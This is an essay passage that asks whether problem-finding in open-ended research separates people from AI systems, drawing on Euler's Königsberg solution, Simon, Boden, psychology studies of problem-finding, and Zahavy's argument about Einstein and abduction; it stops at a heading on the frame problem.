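# Human and AI Problem-Solving in Open-Ended Intellectual Work: Is There a Meaningful Difference?

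## What the question means

Open-ended intellectual work begins without an exact question or an agreed test of success. Much of science, mathematics, philosophy and design is like this. A doctoral student choosing a topic, for example, has nobody to say which one is right and may not learn for years whether the choice was good. AI systems have recently become very good at work that starts with both a question and a test, such as proving a given theorem, making a program faster or predicting the shape of a protein. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can reach new scientific insights, credits them with breakthroughs on longstanding scientific problems and describes them as especially effective where objectives are explicit and outcomes can be verified.

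Researchers disagree about whether AI does open-ended intellectual work the way people do, or eventually could. Most of the disagreement is about problem-finding, which means noticing, choosing or formulating a problem rather than solving one that someone has already stated.

### The claim in three premises

The case for a real difference between people and AI rests on three premises.

1. People at work on one problem notice adjacent problems without anyone asking them to. An adjacent problem is a new one that the current work suggests, such as a generalisation, a variant or an unexplained side result.
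2. AI works within given parameters. Someone else supplies the task, the measure of success, or the concepts in which both are stated.
3. More of the same AI progress (larger models, more training, better tools) will not remove this difference.

Someone could accept the descriptions of people and of present AI and still expect the gap to close within a year or two, so the forecast requires a separate argument.

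People do seem to choose their own research questions. Human research commonly begins with an anomaly, a practical aim, a gap in the literature, a contradiction among models or a new instrument, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, call deciding which questions are worth asking one of the "most distinctly human acts in research". Their example is Einstein, who came to special relativity after noticing that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations treated light in contradictory ways. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, point out that even first-year graduate students have to figure out what to work on.

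But noticing *a* problem is easy, since changing a number in any textbook exercise creates a new one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets a much higher standard for a useful question, which should be unresolved, answerable in principle, connected to existing knowledge, consequential for other beliefs or applications, specific enough to guide an investigation, and important enough to justify the resources required. The premise is interesting only if the problems people notice tend to meet a standard like this. Noticing such problems takes research taste, the ability to judge, before seeing the results, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

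Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) defend the premises about AI in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They review some of the field's best-known successes, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures, and observe that in each case people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. They attribute this division of labour to design choices and argue that scale alone will not fix it. They exempt mathematics because a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

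The exemption is odd, because a proof checker can show whether a proof is right but not whether the theorem was worth proving. One of the plainer admissions of a gap between humans and AI also comes from mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in summer 2026 that the company's Astra model was not "posing interesting new conjectures".

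In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) draw the line elsewhere. They call AI "superb at exploring the adjacent possible", using the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase for the extensions, recombinations and refinements already latent in existing knowledge. They estimate that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers fall into this category. They reserve the creation of new spaces of possibility for people. If they are right, people do notice adjacent problems, but this no longer distinguishes them from AI, and the difference, if there is one, is in creating those new spaces.

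### Three senses of "given"

"Given parameters" can mean a given task, a given measure of success or given concepts. In what Battleday and Gershman call the "easy problem" of science, the solver is given all three. For example, a scientist decides that a program should predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. The scientist also decides how to score the answer, for instance by the average distance of each amino acid from its correct position, and has already settled that sequences and coordinates are the right terms for describing proteins. The remaining work is optimisation, though it may be extremely hard. They call coming up with such a problem the "problem problem".

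A system can be free in one sense and bound in another, which is why arguments about whether AI "only does what it is told" tend to remain unresolved. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe game-playing programs with an artificial curiosity, which rewards them for taking actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict well. Such programs learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores, but their designers had still decided that unpredictability was worth seeking. MatterGen, which Bisht and colleagues discuss, proposes a wide range of new inorganic materials, but a chemist specifies the property they should have. The chemist decides, for example, whether a battery needs better conductivity or easier manufacture.

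Concepts given to a program in advance are the hardest to spot, because a good concept looks obvious afterwards. Battleday and Gershman's example is STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen. Its input was two eighteenth-century beliefs about mercury, already written in terms of which substances react and what they are composed of. It derived a contradiction from these beliefs and resolved it by adding oxygen to one of them. But most continental chemists before Lavoisier would not have thought that air could combine chemically with other substances. Lavoisier had to change what counted as chemistry before this derivation was possible, and STAHLp's input already reflected that change.

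### The seven bridges of Königsberg

An old puzzle illustrates all three senses. The river at Königsberg in Prussia divided the town into four areas, one of them an island, and seven bridges connected them. The puzzle was whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once.

A solver bound to the task can settle this by trying every order of crossing the seven bridges. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders, and none works, so the solver correctly answers "no".

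The mathematician Leonhard Euler wrote his solution to the Königsberg bridge problem in 1735. Barnett's *Early Writings on Graph Theory* (2005) reproduces most of it in English. Euler saw that listing every route would show whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once, but he rejected this method as too laborious for Königsberg and impossible with many more bridges. He asked instead how to find out, for any arrangement of river and bridges, whether such a walk exists.

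Euler named the areas A, B, C and D and wrote a walk as a string of letters, one for each area in the order visited. A walk that crosses each of the seven bridges once has eight letters. Five bridges lead to A, so A must appear three times. Three bridges lead to each of the other areas, so B, C and D must each appear twice. That makes 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 letters, one too many, so no such walk exists.

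Each time a walker passes through an area, they use two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. A walk has only two ends, so it is impossible if more than two areas are odd. By Euler's rule, it is possible from either odd area if there are exactly two, and from anywhere if there are none. Königsberg's four areas have 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, so the walk is impossible there. Euler also noticed a small adjacent problem, crossing every bridge *twice*, which can always be done in Königsberg because doubling the bridges makes every number even.

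Euler departed from the puzzle in each of the three senses. The task changed from one town to all towns, and the measure of success changed from a correct answer to a rule that gives the answer without a search. These changes are separate, because a solver could choose its own towns and still aim only for correct answers, listing the routes for each town. That would work well until there were too many routes to list. The fifteen bridges in Euler's second example can be put in about 1.3 trillion orders.

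The Königsberg bridge puzzle was posed in terms of a map and a walk, and Euler had to find the concepts for solving it. He ignored distance and shape and kept only which areas each bridge joins. Mathematicians now call the areas vertices, the bridges edges and the whole thing a graph, and they treat his paper as the start of graph theory. Suppose a program received a table of a thousand towns, with one column for whether a walk crossing every bridge exactly once exists and another for the number of areas with an odd number of bridges. The program would find Euler's rule almost at once, but whoever chose the second column would already have done most of Euler's work.

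Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, makes a similar point with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. A computer adds them one by one and gets 5,050. Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, giving fifty pairs that each sum to 101. Both methods give the right answer, but the computer's makes no use of the structure Gauss saw.

*An Historical Note* (Sachs, Stiebitz and Wilson, 1988) discusses letters showing that other people put the puzzle to Euler. He called it "banal", but took it up because neither geometry, algebra nor the art of counting was enough to solve it. In April 1736 he was still telling a friend, the mayor of Danzig, that the solution had little to do with mathematics. The name he eventually used for the new subject, the "geometry of position", came from Leibniz. He never proved that the walk always exists when his conditions hold, and no valid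 proof appeared until 1873. Euler was therefore given the starting problem and part of the conceptual frame, and he added the generalisation and the method unprompted. If a test required freedom from all outside parameters, Euler would fail it, as would machines.

### Ill-structured problems and kinds of creativity

Two older vocabularies run through this debate. One belongs to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

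- there is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
- the starting point, the goal and everything in between can be represented in some defined space;
- so can the possible moves;
- so can any knowledge that the solver might acquire along the way;
- where the problem involves acting on the world, the representation matches the laws of nature accurately;
- all this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

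The seven-bridge puzzle easily meets the criteria for a well-structured problem. An ill-structured problem fails one or more of them, as in Simon's example of designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design and cannot list in advance every structure and material worth considering (Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides). Plans also predict the real building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. As the work goes on, the problem breaks into smaller ones, such as designing the heating system, that are fairly well structured on their own.

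Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, apply this distinction to AI. They say that language models are increasingly good at well-structured tasks, but that scientific breakthroughs more often come from problem-finding, which is frequently ill structured and where experienced researchers report that AI often falls short. Simon, however, wrote his paper to argue that no real boundary separates the two sorts of problem, and that machines would need no new kind of process to solve ill-structured ones. On his account, problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Even proving a theorem in logic stops being well structured once the prover may use ideas from outside the original terms. Whether a problem is ill structured therefore depends on the solver as well as the problem, so calling it ill structured doesn't settle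 what a better solver could do.

The other vocabulary comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted style of thinking to find out what its rules allow. Transformational creativity means changing the rules, as when Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring at a time when chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. Other chemists' work on ring-shaped compounds over the following decades was exploratory.

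Boden concedes that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental. She also holds that professional scientists and artists mostly explore, so comparing AI with Kekulé holds it to a standard that most researchers rarely meet either.

In 2009, Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer, because choosing apt combinations takes vast knowledge of the world. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* nearly reverses this ranking, describing current AI as very strong at recombining existing ideas and weak at building deep new theory. Today's ranking may last longer than Boden's did, but the earlier reversal is a reason to doubt it.

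### How a present-day model is trained and run

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. In the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. Jimenez and colleagues note that to predict efficiently, the model ends up reconstructing concepts that people recognise as their own. At this stage, its concepts therefore come from what people have written.

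Post-training comes next. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Some post-training steers the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues worry that this pulls the model towards consensus, which is a drawback when generating hypotheses. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* describes as learning through extensive trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that successful lines of reasoning become more likely.

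Much of this training uses checkable tasks, whose answers a program or proof checker can score automatically, because nobody could mark so many attempts by hand. Mathematics and programming supply many such tasks, but finding a question worth asking has no answer key. This is a good reason to expect models to be better at solving problems than at finding them. It doesn't prove that they can't find them, since skills learned on one kind of task may carry over to another.

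An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A person or another program gives it a goal. The model writes a next step, such as a search or a piece of code, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a set limit. Many systems also add a memory and several copies of the model in different roles, usually including a critic.

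An agent gets most of its concepts from the training text, a measure of success from the scoring, and its task from the instruction. Only the task is easy to change. Bisht and colleagues object that problem selection happens before anyone starts the agent. This seems a fair description of usual practice, but a user could also type "find something interesting in these data and pursue it". An agent that has only received fixed tasks has had no chance to show whether it could choose one.

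### What would make a difference meaningful

In the strongest sense, a meaningful difference would be a difference in kind, where people do something in finding problems that AI cannot do at all, however good it becomes at everything else. A single clear case of a machine doing it would refute that claim. Few of the sceptics go so far. Bisht and colleagues call problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving, but they don't think AI scientists are impossible, only that the present design is wrong for the job. Battleday and Gershman say the "problem problem" is beyond the algorithms of 2024, but propose building better ones by studying how scientists handle it. These writers attribute the barrier to a particular way of building AI, which leaves open that another way might avoid it.

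A difference of degree could also matter if it lasts. People might find good problems more often than AI does, or with fewer bad ones mixed in, and keep that lead through several generations of models. Evidence for such a lead would have to be a rate measured the same way at successive dates, since anecdotes are of little use here. A small gap that persists would be more meaningful in this sense than a large one that halves every year. Ting and colleagues leave open whether the limits they see are technical or fundamental.

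Finally, a difference may matter for how people and machines divide the work, even if it is shallow and temporary. Ting and colleagues consider an arrangement in which AI solves problems and people find them, and worry that scientists who stop solving problems may lose the expertise needed to find them. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would base mathematicians' credit on a similar division. An evaluator would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even where a human did it by hand, and credit what is left: the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation, the creation of concepts. What is left depends on the tools, so if next year's tools can choose good problems, a mathematician would get no credit for choosing one under Guo's rule.

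## How people find new problems

Psychologists began measuring problem-finding in the 1960s, when Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi of the University of Chicago watched students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago make still-life drawings. Their full study, *The Creative Vision* (1976), remains the best-known evidence that finding problems is a skill of its own.

### The art students

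Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how 31 students came to a studio one at a time. Each had an hour to choose from the same 27 objects, which included a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism, arrange his choices on an empty table and draw them. About half seemed to know what they wanted and set to work. The others picked objects up, turned them over, rearranged them and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

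The researchers scored how many objects each student handled before drawing, how much he explored them and how unusual his choices were. Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings. Abdulla (2016) reports in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* that the exploration scores had a correlation of .54 with the ratings for originality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a strong correlation for psychology, though with only 31 students the 95% confidence interval runs from about .23 to .75.

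Five years after graduation, the researchers interviewed 27 of the students and recorded their gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum purchases. Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, says the problem-finders were far more successful. Of the 11 students who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. Sawyer does not give the drop-out rate for the other students, so we can't compare the two groups on this measure.

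The students were all men at one school. Those who cared most about art may have both explored longer and stuck with it. The judges also came from the same art world that would later decide who got gallery shows, so the ratings and the careers are not really independent tests. More important for the first premise, the researchers told everyone to draw a still life. They measured how students formulated a problem within an assignment, and the students had no chance to notice and pursue an unrelated one.

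Later results are mixed. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and found a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them. Abdulla pooled 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found an average correlation of .22 between problem-finding and creativity, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. The results differed far more from study to study than chance would explain. Most of the studies Abdulla reviewed on the creative process measured creativity with tests of divergent thinking, such as listing as many square things as possible, so the average is weak evidence about whether good problem-finders do better work.

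It isn't clear whether people who ask many questions also ask good ones. Arlin tested sixty women in their final year of college in 1975. The quality of their questions correlated modestly with some creativity scores, but the number of questions correlated with none. Artley and colleagues tested 84 undergraduates in 1980 and found the reverse, with correlations of .47 for quantity and −.07 for quality.

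Rostan's 1994 study, which Abdulla also describes, is the closest to research work. It compared critically acclaimed artists and scientists with competent but less acclaimed ones, 80 men in total. The acclaimed group spent a larger share of their time finding the problem. This fits the art-school result, but acclaim may also give people the freedom to take their time.

### Pólya's moves and Lakatos's counterexamples

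Mathematicians have gone further than psychologists in describing how one problem leads to another. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya advised anyone stuck on a problem to try a related one, mainly as a way to solve the original. He also told readers who had finished a problem to look for more nearby, because he thought good problems, like mushrooms, grow in clusters.

One of his examples is the long diagonal of a rectangular box, from one corner to the opposite one. If the sides are a, b and c, its length is √(a² + b² + c²). His moves turn this into new problems straight away:

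- Generalise: what is the diagonal of a "box" in four dimensions, or in n? (The formula simply gains more squares.)
- Specialise: in a cube of side a, the diagonal is a√3, so the side and the diagonal can never both be whole numbers.
- Drop a condition: if the corners need not be right angles, the three sides no longer fix the diagonal. What else must one know?
- Vary the data: which boxes have whole numbers for all three sides and the diagonal? A box of 3 by 4 by 12 works, with a diagonal of 13.

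The last of these leads to a much harder problem, in which the diagonals of the faces must be whole numbers too. A box of 44 by 117 by 240 has face diagonals of 125, 244 and 267, but its long diagonal is about 270.6. Euler studied boxes of this kind in the eighteenth century. More than two hundred years later, mathematicians were still looking for one that meets every condition.

A couple of routine moves lead from a school exercise to a famous hard problem. The same moves also lead to many dull problems, and Pólya offers no rule for telling the two kinds apart in advance.

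The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a less mechanical route in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). An imaginary class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A student brings up a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4.

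The class can refuse to count the hollow cube as a proper solid, a tactic Lakatos called monster-barring. Or it can retreat to solids with no dents or holes, which is safe but excludes many cases where the formula works. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat, as if the solid were a hollow rubber skin. This can't work for the hollow cube, because its surface comes in two separate pieces. The class therefore adds the hidden assumption to the theorem, and in doing so forms a new concept, that of a solid whose surface will stretch flat once a face is removed.

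A square picture frame fails the same step, but its total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Explaining why one total is 4 and the other is 0 is an adjacent problem, which someone would notice only after taking the counterexamples seriously. The answer depends on how many separate surfaces and holes each solid has, a question now studied in topology.

Unlike Pólya's moves, Lakatos's account explains how work on a problem can change the terms in which people state it. However, he greatly simplified the history by presenting more than a century of work by many mathematicians as one classroom discussion, when most of them never debated each other in person.

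### What working scientists choose

Most research involves much less upheaval, and Thomas Kuhn called it "normal science" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (Cohen, 2026) summarises normal science as puzzle-solving within a discipline's existing framework. For Kuhn, the framework also largely determines which puzzles researchers choose, because it indicates which ones are likely to have solutions. New questions arise when researchers keep finding anomalies, results that do not fit the framework, until they can no longer set them aside.

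Cohen's example of a good question is one Benoît Mandelbrot asked in 1967, "How long is the coast of Britain?" A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, so the measured length keeps growing as the ruler shrinks. Mandelbrot saw that small stretches of coast resemble large ones, and fractal geometry grew out of this. Lewis Fry Richardson had already collected the inconsistent measurements, so others could have seen the anomaly and asked the same question.

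In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) measured how often biomedical researchers go beyond what has already been studied. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same abstract. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers repeated links already in the literature, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and only 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network.

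These shares barely moved in 25 years, although the number of unexplored links for every known link rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the unexplored links were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of the new possibilities.

Riskier papers received more citations. Papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations in the three years after publication, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. But a project that never reaches publication gets no citations. On average, then, a new-link project matches a safe one only if it is published at least 76% as often (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real odds are worse, which would make the safe choice rational for anyone who only wants citations. Their view is sensible,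 but it is a guess because their data didn't include failed projects.

They also looked at papers by winners of 137 prizes and found that these papers contained somewhat more new chemicals, and more new links within existing clusters of related chemicals. They suggest that scientists take risks for an occasional chance at greatness.

Moving to a distant field seems to reduce the chance of success even more. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes an analysis of 26 million papers in which just over 7% of papers by veterans of a discipline reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2% of those by newcomers. The further authors moved from their own field, the worse their papers did. Citations may partly reflect familiarity, but these figures suggest that researchers are much more likely to succeed with an adjacent problem than a distant one.

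These data don't show that scientists fail to notice new problems. Whether two chemicals appear in the same abstract is a crude measure of what question is being asked, and someone can ask an original question about a pair that thousands of papers have mentioned. More importantly, the data cover only what people published. A chemist may notice ten odd results in a year and shelve nine because the grant is for something else. Evans, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), wants funders to support individual investigators independently of the project, so they can spread their risks. That proposal only makes sense if scientists have bolder ideas that they are not pursuing.

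### How much is left to intuition

People often credit a good choice of problem to intuition. Some of that turns out to be fairly ordinary. Foster and colleagues modelled all the researchers in their data as one imaginary scientist who picks links at random, with a bias towards some kinds. The chance of picking a new link between known chemicals is

P(new) = νN / (νN + ρR + J)

where N is the number of possible new links, R is the number of past links (counting every repetition) and J is the number of chemicals still to be explored. The weights ν and ρ stand for the community's taste for new and repeated links. With weights fitted to the previous six years, the model's predicted shares had a correlation of .983 with the real ones.

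The fit is less impressive than it sounds, since the shares hardly changed from year to year. Still, the model can predict the overall mix of cautious and adventurous work without assuming any insight. It can't predict which new link within a cluster a good chemist will try, because it treats all the unexplored pairs there as equally attractive. The 181,078 chemicals in the network can form about 16 billion pairs.

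The other accounts have the same gap. Pólya explains where variants come from, and Lakatos explains what to do with a counterexample once somebody has produced it. The art-school scores reflect how much a student explored, but not how he knew when an arrangement was good enough to stop. None of these accounts explains research taste or the closely related ability to see that a result is odd, which requires a fairly exact idea of what should have happened. Much of both probably comes from experience. Nobody has yet written either down as a procedure, but these accounts don't show that they can't be explained.

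Intuition also has drawbacks. A person may sometimes feel that one question is the right one only because they didn't think of the others. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, review research on why people miss problems. People can consider only a few possibilities at a time, they impose constraints that nobody set, and they hurry towards solutions before they have explored the problem.

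### Which people to compare with AI

The first premise is about what people ordinarily do, so the fair comparison is the working researcher. On the evidence above, working researchers mostly stay close to known work, can reach adjacent problems by fairly simple moves, and pursue a limited number of them. A machine that did the same would not fall short of normal human practice. That practice varies with age, with younger scientists leaning towards disruptive work and older ones towards combining existing ideas, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*.

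Mandelbrot is the right comparison only for the stronger claim that some people can create new concepts and no machine can. His example is also subject to survivorship bias, because plenty of people have asked questions as odd as his about coastlines, and nobody remembers the ones that led nowhere.

Csikszentmihalyi (1998), in *Creativity and Genius*, came to locate genius in a system made up of the person, a cultural domain such as mathematics, and the social field around it, rather than in the person alone. If he is right, much of what looks like an individual's gift for finding problems is the work of colleagues, referees and successors who picked out the good questions afterwards. It would be unfair to compare the questions that survived this process with the unfiltered output of one language model. A fair comparison would set the whole field against a large number of AI agents, with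 someone or something sorting their questions for just as long.

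## The view that the difference is one of kind

Some writers think that no number of AI agents could do what a single scientist does. They hold that people reach new problems and ideas in a way that language models, or perhaps all computers, cannot. They support this with arguments about abduction, relevance and having something at stake.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three kinds of inference. Suppose that running the heater and the kettle together trips the circuit breaker in a shared flat.

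- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. A tenant who knows the rule and sees both appliances running concludes that the breaker will trip.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule. The breaker has tripped on each of the six evenings when both were running, so the tenant concludes that running both trips it.
- Abduction goes from a surprising result to a hypothesis that would explain it. The tenant comes home, finds the breaker off and guesses that a flatmate ran both.

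Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The flatmate may have been away all day, and the real cause may be water in the wiring.

Peirce thought only abduction introduces new ideas, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues explain in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models. But he sometimes used the word for coming up with hypotheses and sometimes for choosing between them, and AI researchers still use it both ways. Blaming the flatmate means choosing a familiar cause, which doctors and mechanics do every day. The argument against AI concerns explanations that nobody has thought of yet.

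### Einstein's route to general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, starts from Einstein's sketch in a letter to Maurice Solovine. The sketch shows experience at the bottom and a theory's axioms at the top, with an intuitive jump from experience to the axioms. Logic comes in only after the jump, when the scientist deduces consequences from the axioms and checks them against experience. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He allows that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but he asks where those assumptions came from.

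In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to write a review of relativity. The theory covered only observers moving at constant velocity, and Einstein wanted to extend it to acceleration. He then had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Similarly, someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and uniform acceleration are the same thing, which is the equivalence principle. By 1912 he had inferred from it that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

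The rest took three more years. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces. In 1913 they considered equations very close to the right ones but dropped them because they wrongly believed these equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein returned to the idea in 1915 and finished that November.

Zahavy's argument has four premises:

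1. Einstein could not have deduced the equivalence principle, because it was a starting point and did not follow from existing physics.
2. He could not have reached it by induction, because Newton's theory left almost no error to correct.
3. He reached it by imagining a bodily experience.
4. Language models have no such experience to draw on.

The second premise is the most interesting. A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory treats the two as equal, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Arthur Eddington measured starlight bending near the Sun only years after Einstein had finished general relativity. A program that improves by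 reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no errors to reduce.

This is a good argument against a program that fits curves to the positions of planets, but a language model's training reduces errors in predicting text, and the physics texts of 1907 contained physicists' puzzles as well as their measurements. One puzzle was that Newton's gravity acted across empty space, while in the newer theory of electromagnetism forces acted through fields. Zahavy grants that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a clash of this kind. He adds, correctly, that finding an error is different from finding the fix, but finding the clash is finding the problem. He denies that language models can take the next step, which is to form a new concept that resolves the clash.

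Einstein also had a surprising fact to work from: all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which he called an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law." Newton's theory predicts this correctly by setting inertial and gravitational mass equal, but it doesn't explain why they are equal. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences would therefore have had a clue, even without a prediction error.

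Zahavy considers a related reply, that Einstein was simplifying physics by unifying gravity and inertia. He answers that the theory became much more complicated before it became simpler, so a system that favors simple theories might have posited the planet Vulcan instead. This would be a problem for a system that requires improvement at every step, but many search methods allow temporary setbacks. For example, a chess program can sacrifice its queen to gain an advantage later.

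### Whether the jump needs a body

One case shows that bodily imagination can lead to a new axiom, not that it is the only way to reach one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter and radiation exchange energy only in fixed units of size E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. He reached this proposal through Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the ways to distribute energy, without imagining any sensation.

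Balani and Panda say that Planck was reacting to the classical prediction that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. This is doubtful, since he was mainly trying to derive a formula he had already fitted to measurements. The example still counts against the third premise, because he reasoned mathematically either way.

They also describe two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody had quantum field theory in 1907 and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for. Farmer suggests that Einstein's step may have been to recognise that two separately defined quantities were the same, which a diagram can sometimes reveal without any bodily experience. Zahavy himself mentions Kepler, whose strong belief that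 the Sun must be central came from philosophy.

It is also unclear how much the imagined lift contributed. Newton's theory already predicts what a passenger in the lift would see, so an ordinary physics simulator could have produced the scene. Einstein's new step was to treat the likeness between gravity and acceleration as an identity. Zahavy separates imagining the scene from taking this step, and says that existing tests already cover the logical side of the second stage. One such test is ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. If so, a better simulator would supply the easier of the two stages.

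Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. His remedy is another kind of AI, a world model that simulates physical surroundings and lets an agent act in them, and he mentions Google DeepMind's Genie as an early example. His conclusion therefore applies at most to models that learn from text. Even for those models, the argument shows only that Einstein used something they lack, and they might be able to make the jump by other means.

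The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a narrower version of the claim. Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, and denies only that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet. This version is more defensible but would be hard to test. For example, Einstein had read Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton on inertia, which someone could call a template.

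The tests so far cover smaller steps. According to *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models explained observations very accurately in simple invented worlds when one hypothesis was missing. Balani and Panda note that the models' performance fell sharply as the worlds became more complex.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether a model can abandon its default answer when the rules exclude it. In their simplest puzzle, the data fit a hidden collection containing a single object. The rules then require an operation that swaps some objects but leaves a marked one in place, and they allow at most three objects. One or two objects aren't enough, so the solver has to invent two that don't appear in the data. Across fourteen models and three families of such puzzles, the models gave the excluded default once in 13,300 answers.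 On one family, three of the models were right in 159 of 162 trials.

That is evidence against the idea that models can't abandon an obvious answer. But Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide which parts of physics to keep. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that AI systems such as Co-Scientist generated. But a good laboratory hypothesis doesn't usually need new axioms. A more direct test would use a model trained only on texts from before 1907, and researchers have begun trying such experiments.

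### Jumps in mathematics

Zahavy designed his remedy for the physical sciences and says little about mathematics, where there is no physical situation like the lift to imagine. Gangloff (2026) addresses mathematics in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* and finds that no single kind of jump produces its new concepts. Some come from formalising an existing practice, some from borrowing an idea from science, some from a persistent problem, and some from connecting distant fields.

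Gangloff's clearest example is Alan Turing, who in 1936 turned the work of a human clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object. Once someone has proposed such an object, a program could score it by how many interesting theorems follow. Gangloff thinks the hard part comes earlier, in seeing that a clerk's routine could be studied mathematically. Systems such as AlphaEvolve search among objects of a type that someone has already named.

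Gangloff is more hopeful about borrowing from science. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to distinguish abstract systems that mathematicians had not been able to tell apart. Gangloff thinks a world model that had learned which quantities stay the same across many simulated experiments might make a similar transfer.

Gangloff grants that current systems are already good at finding examples and counterexamples, and at making simple transfers between fields. He holds that they cannot, even in principle, invent a new kind of concept if they can only recombine a fixed stock of ideas. He acknowledges that this is a conjecture based on what AI has produced so far. That record is poor support for a claim about what is possible in principle, because the next result could change it.

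### The frame problem

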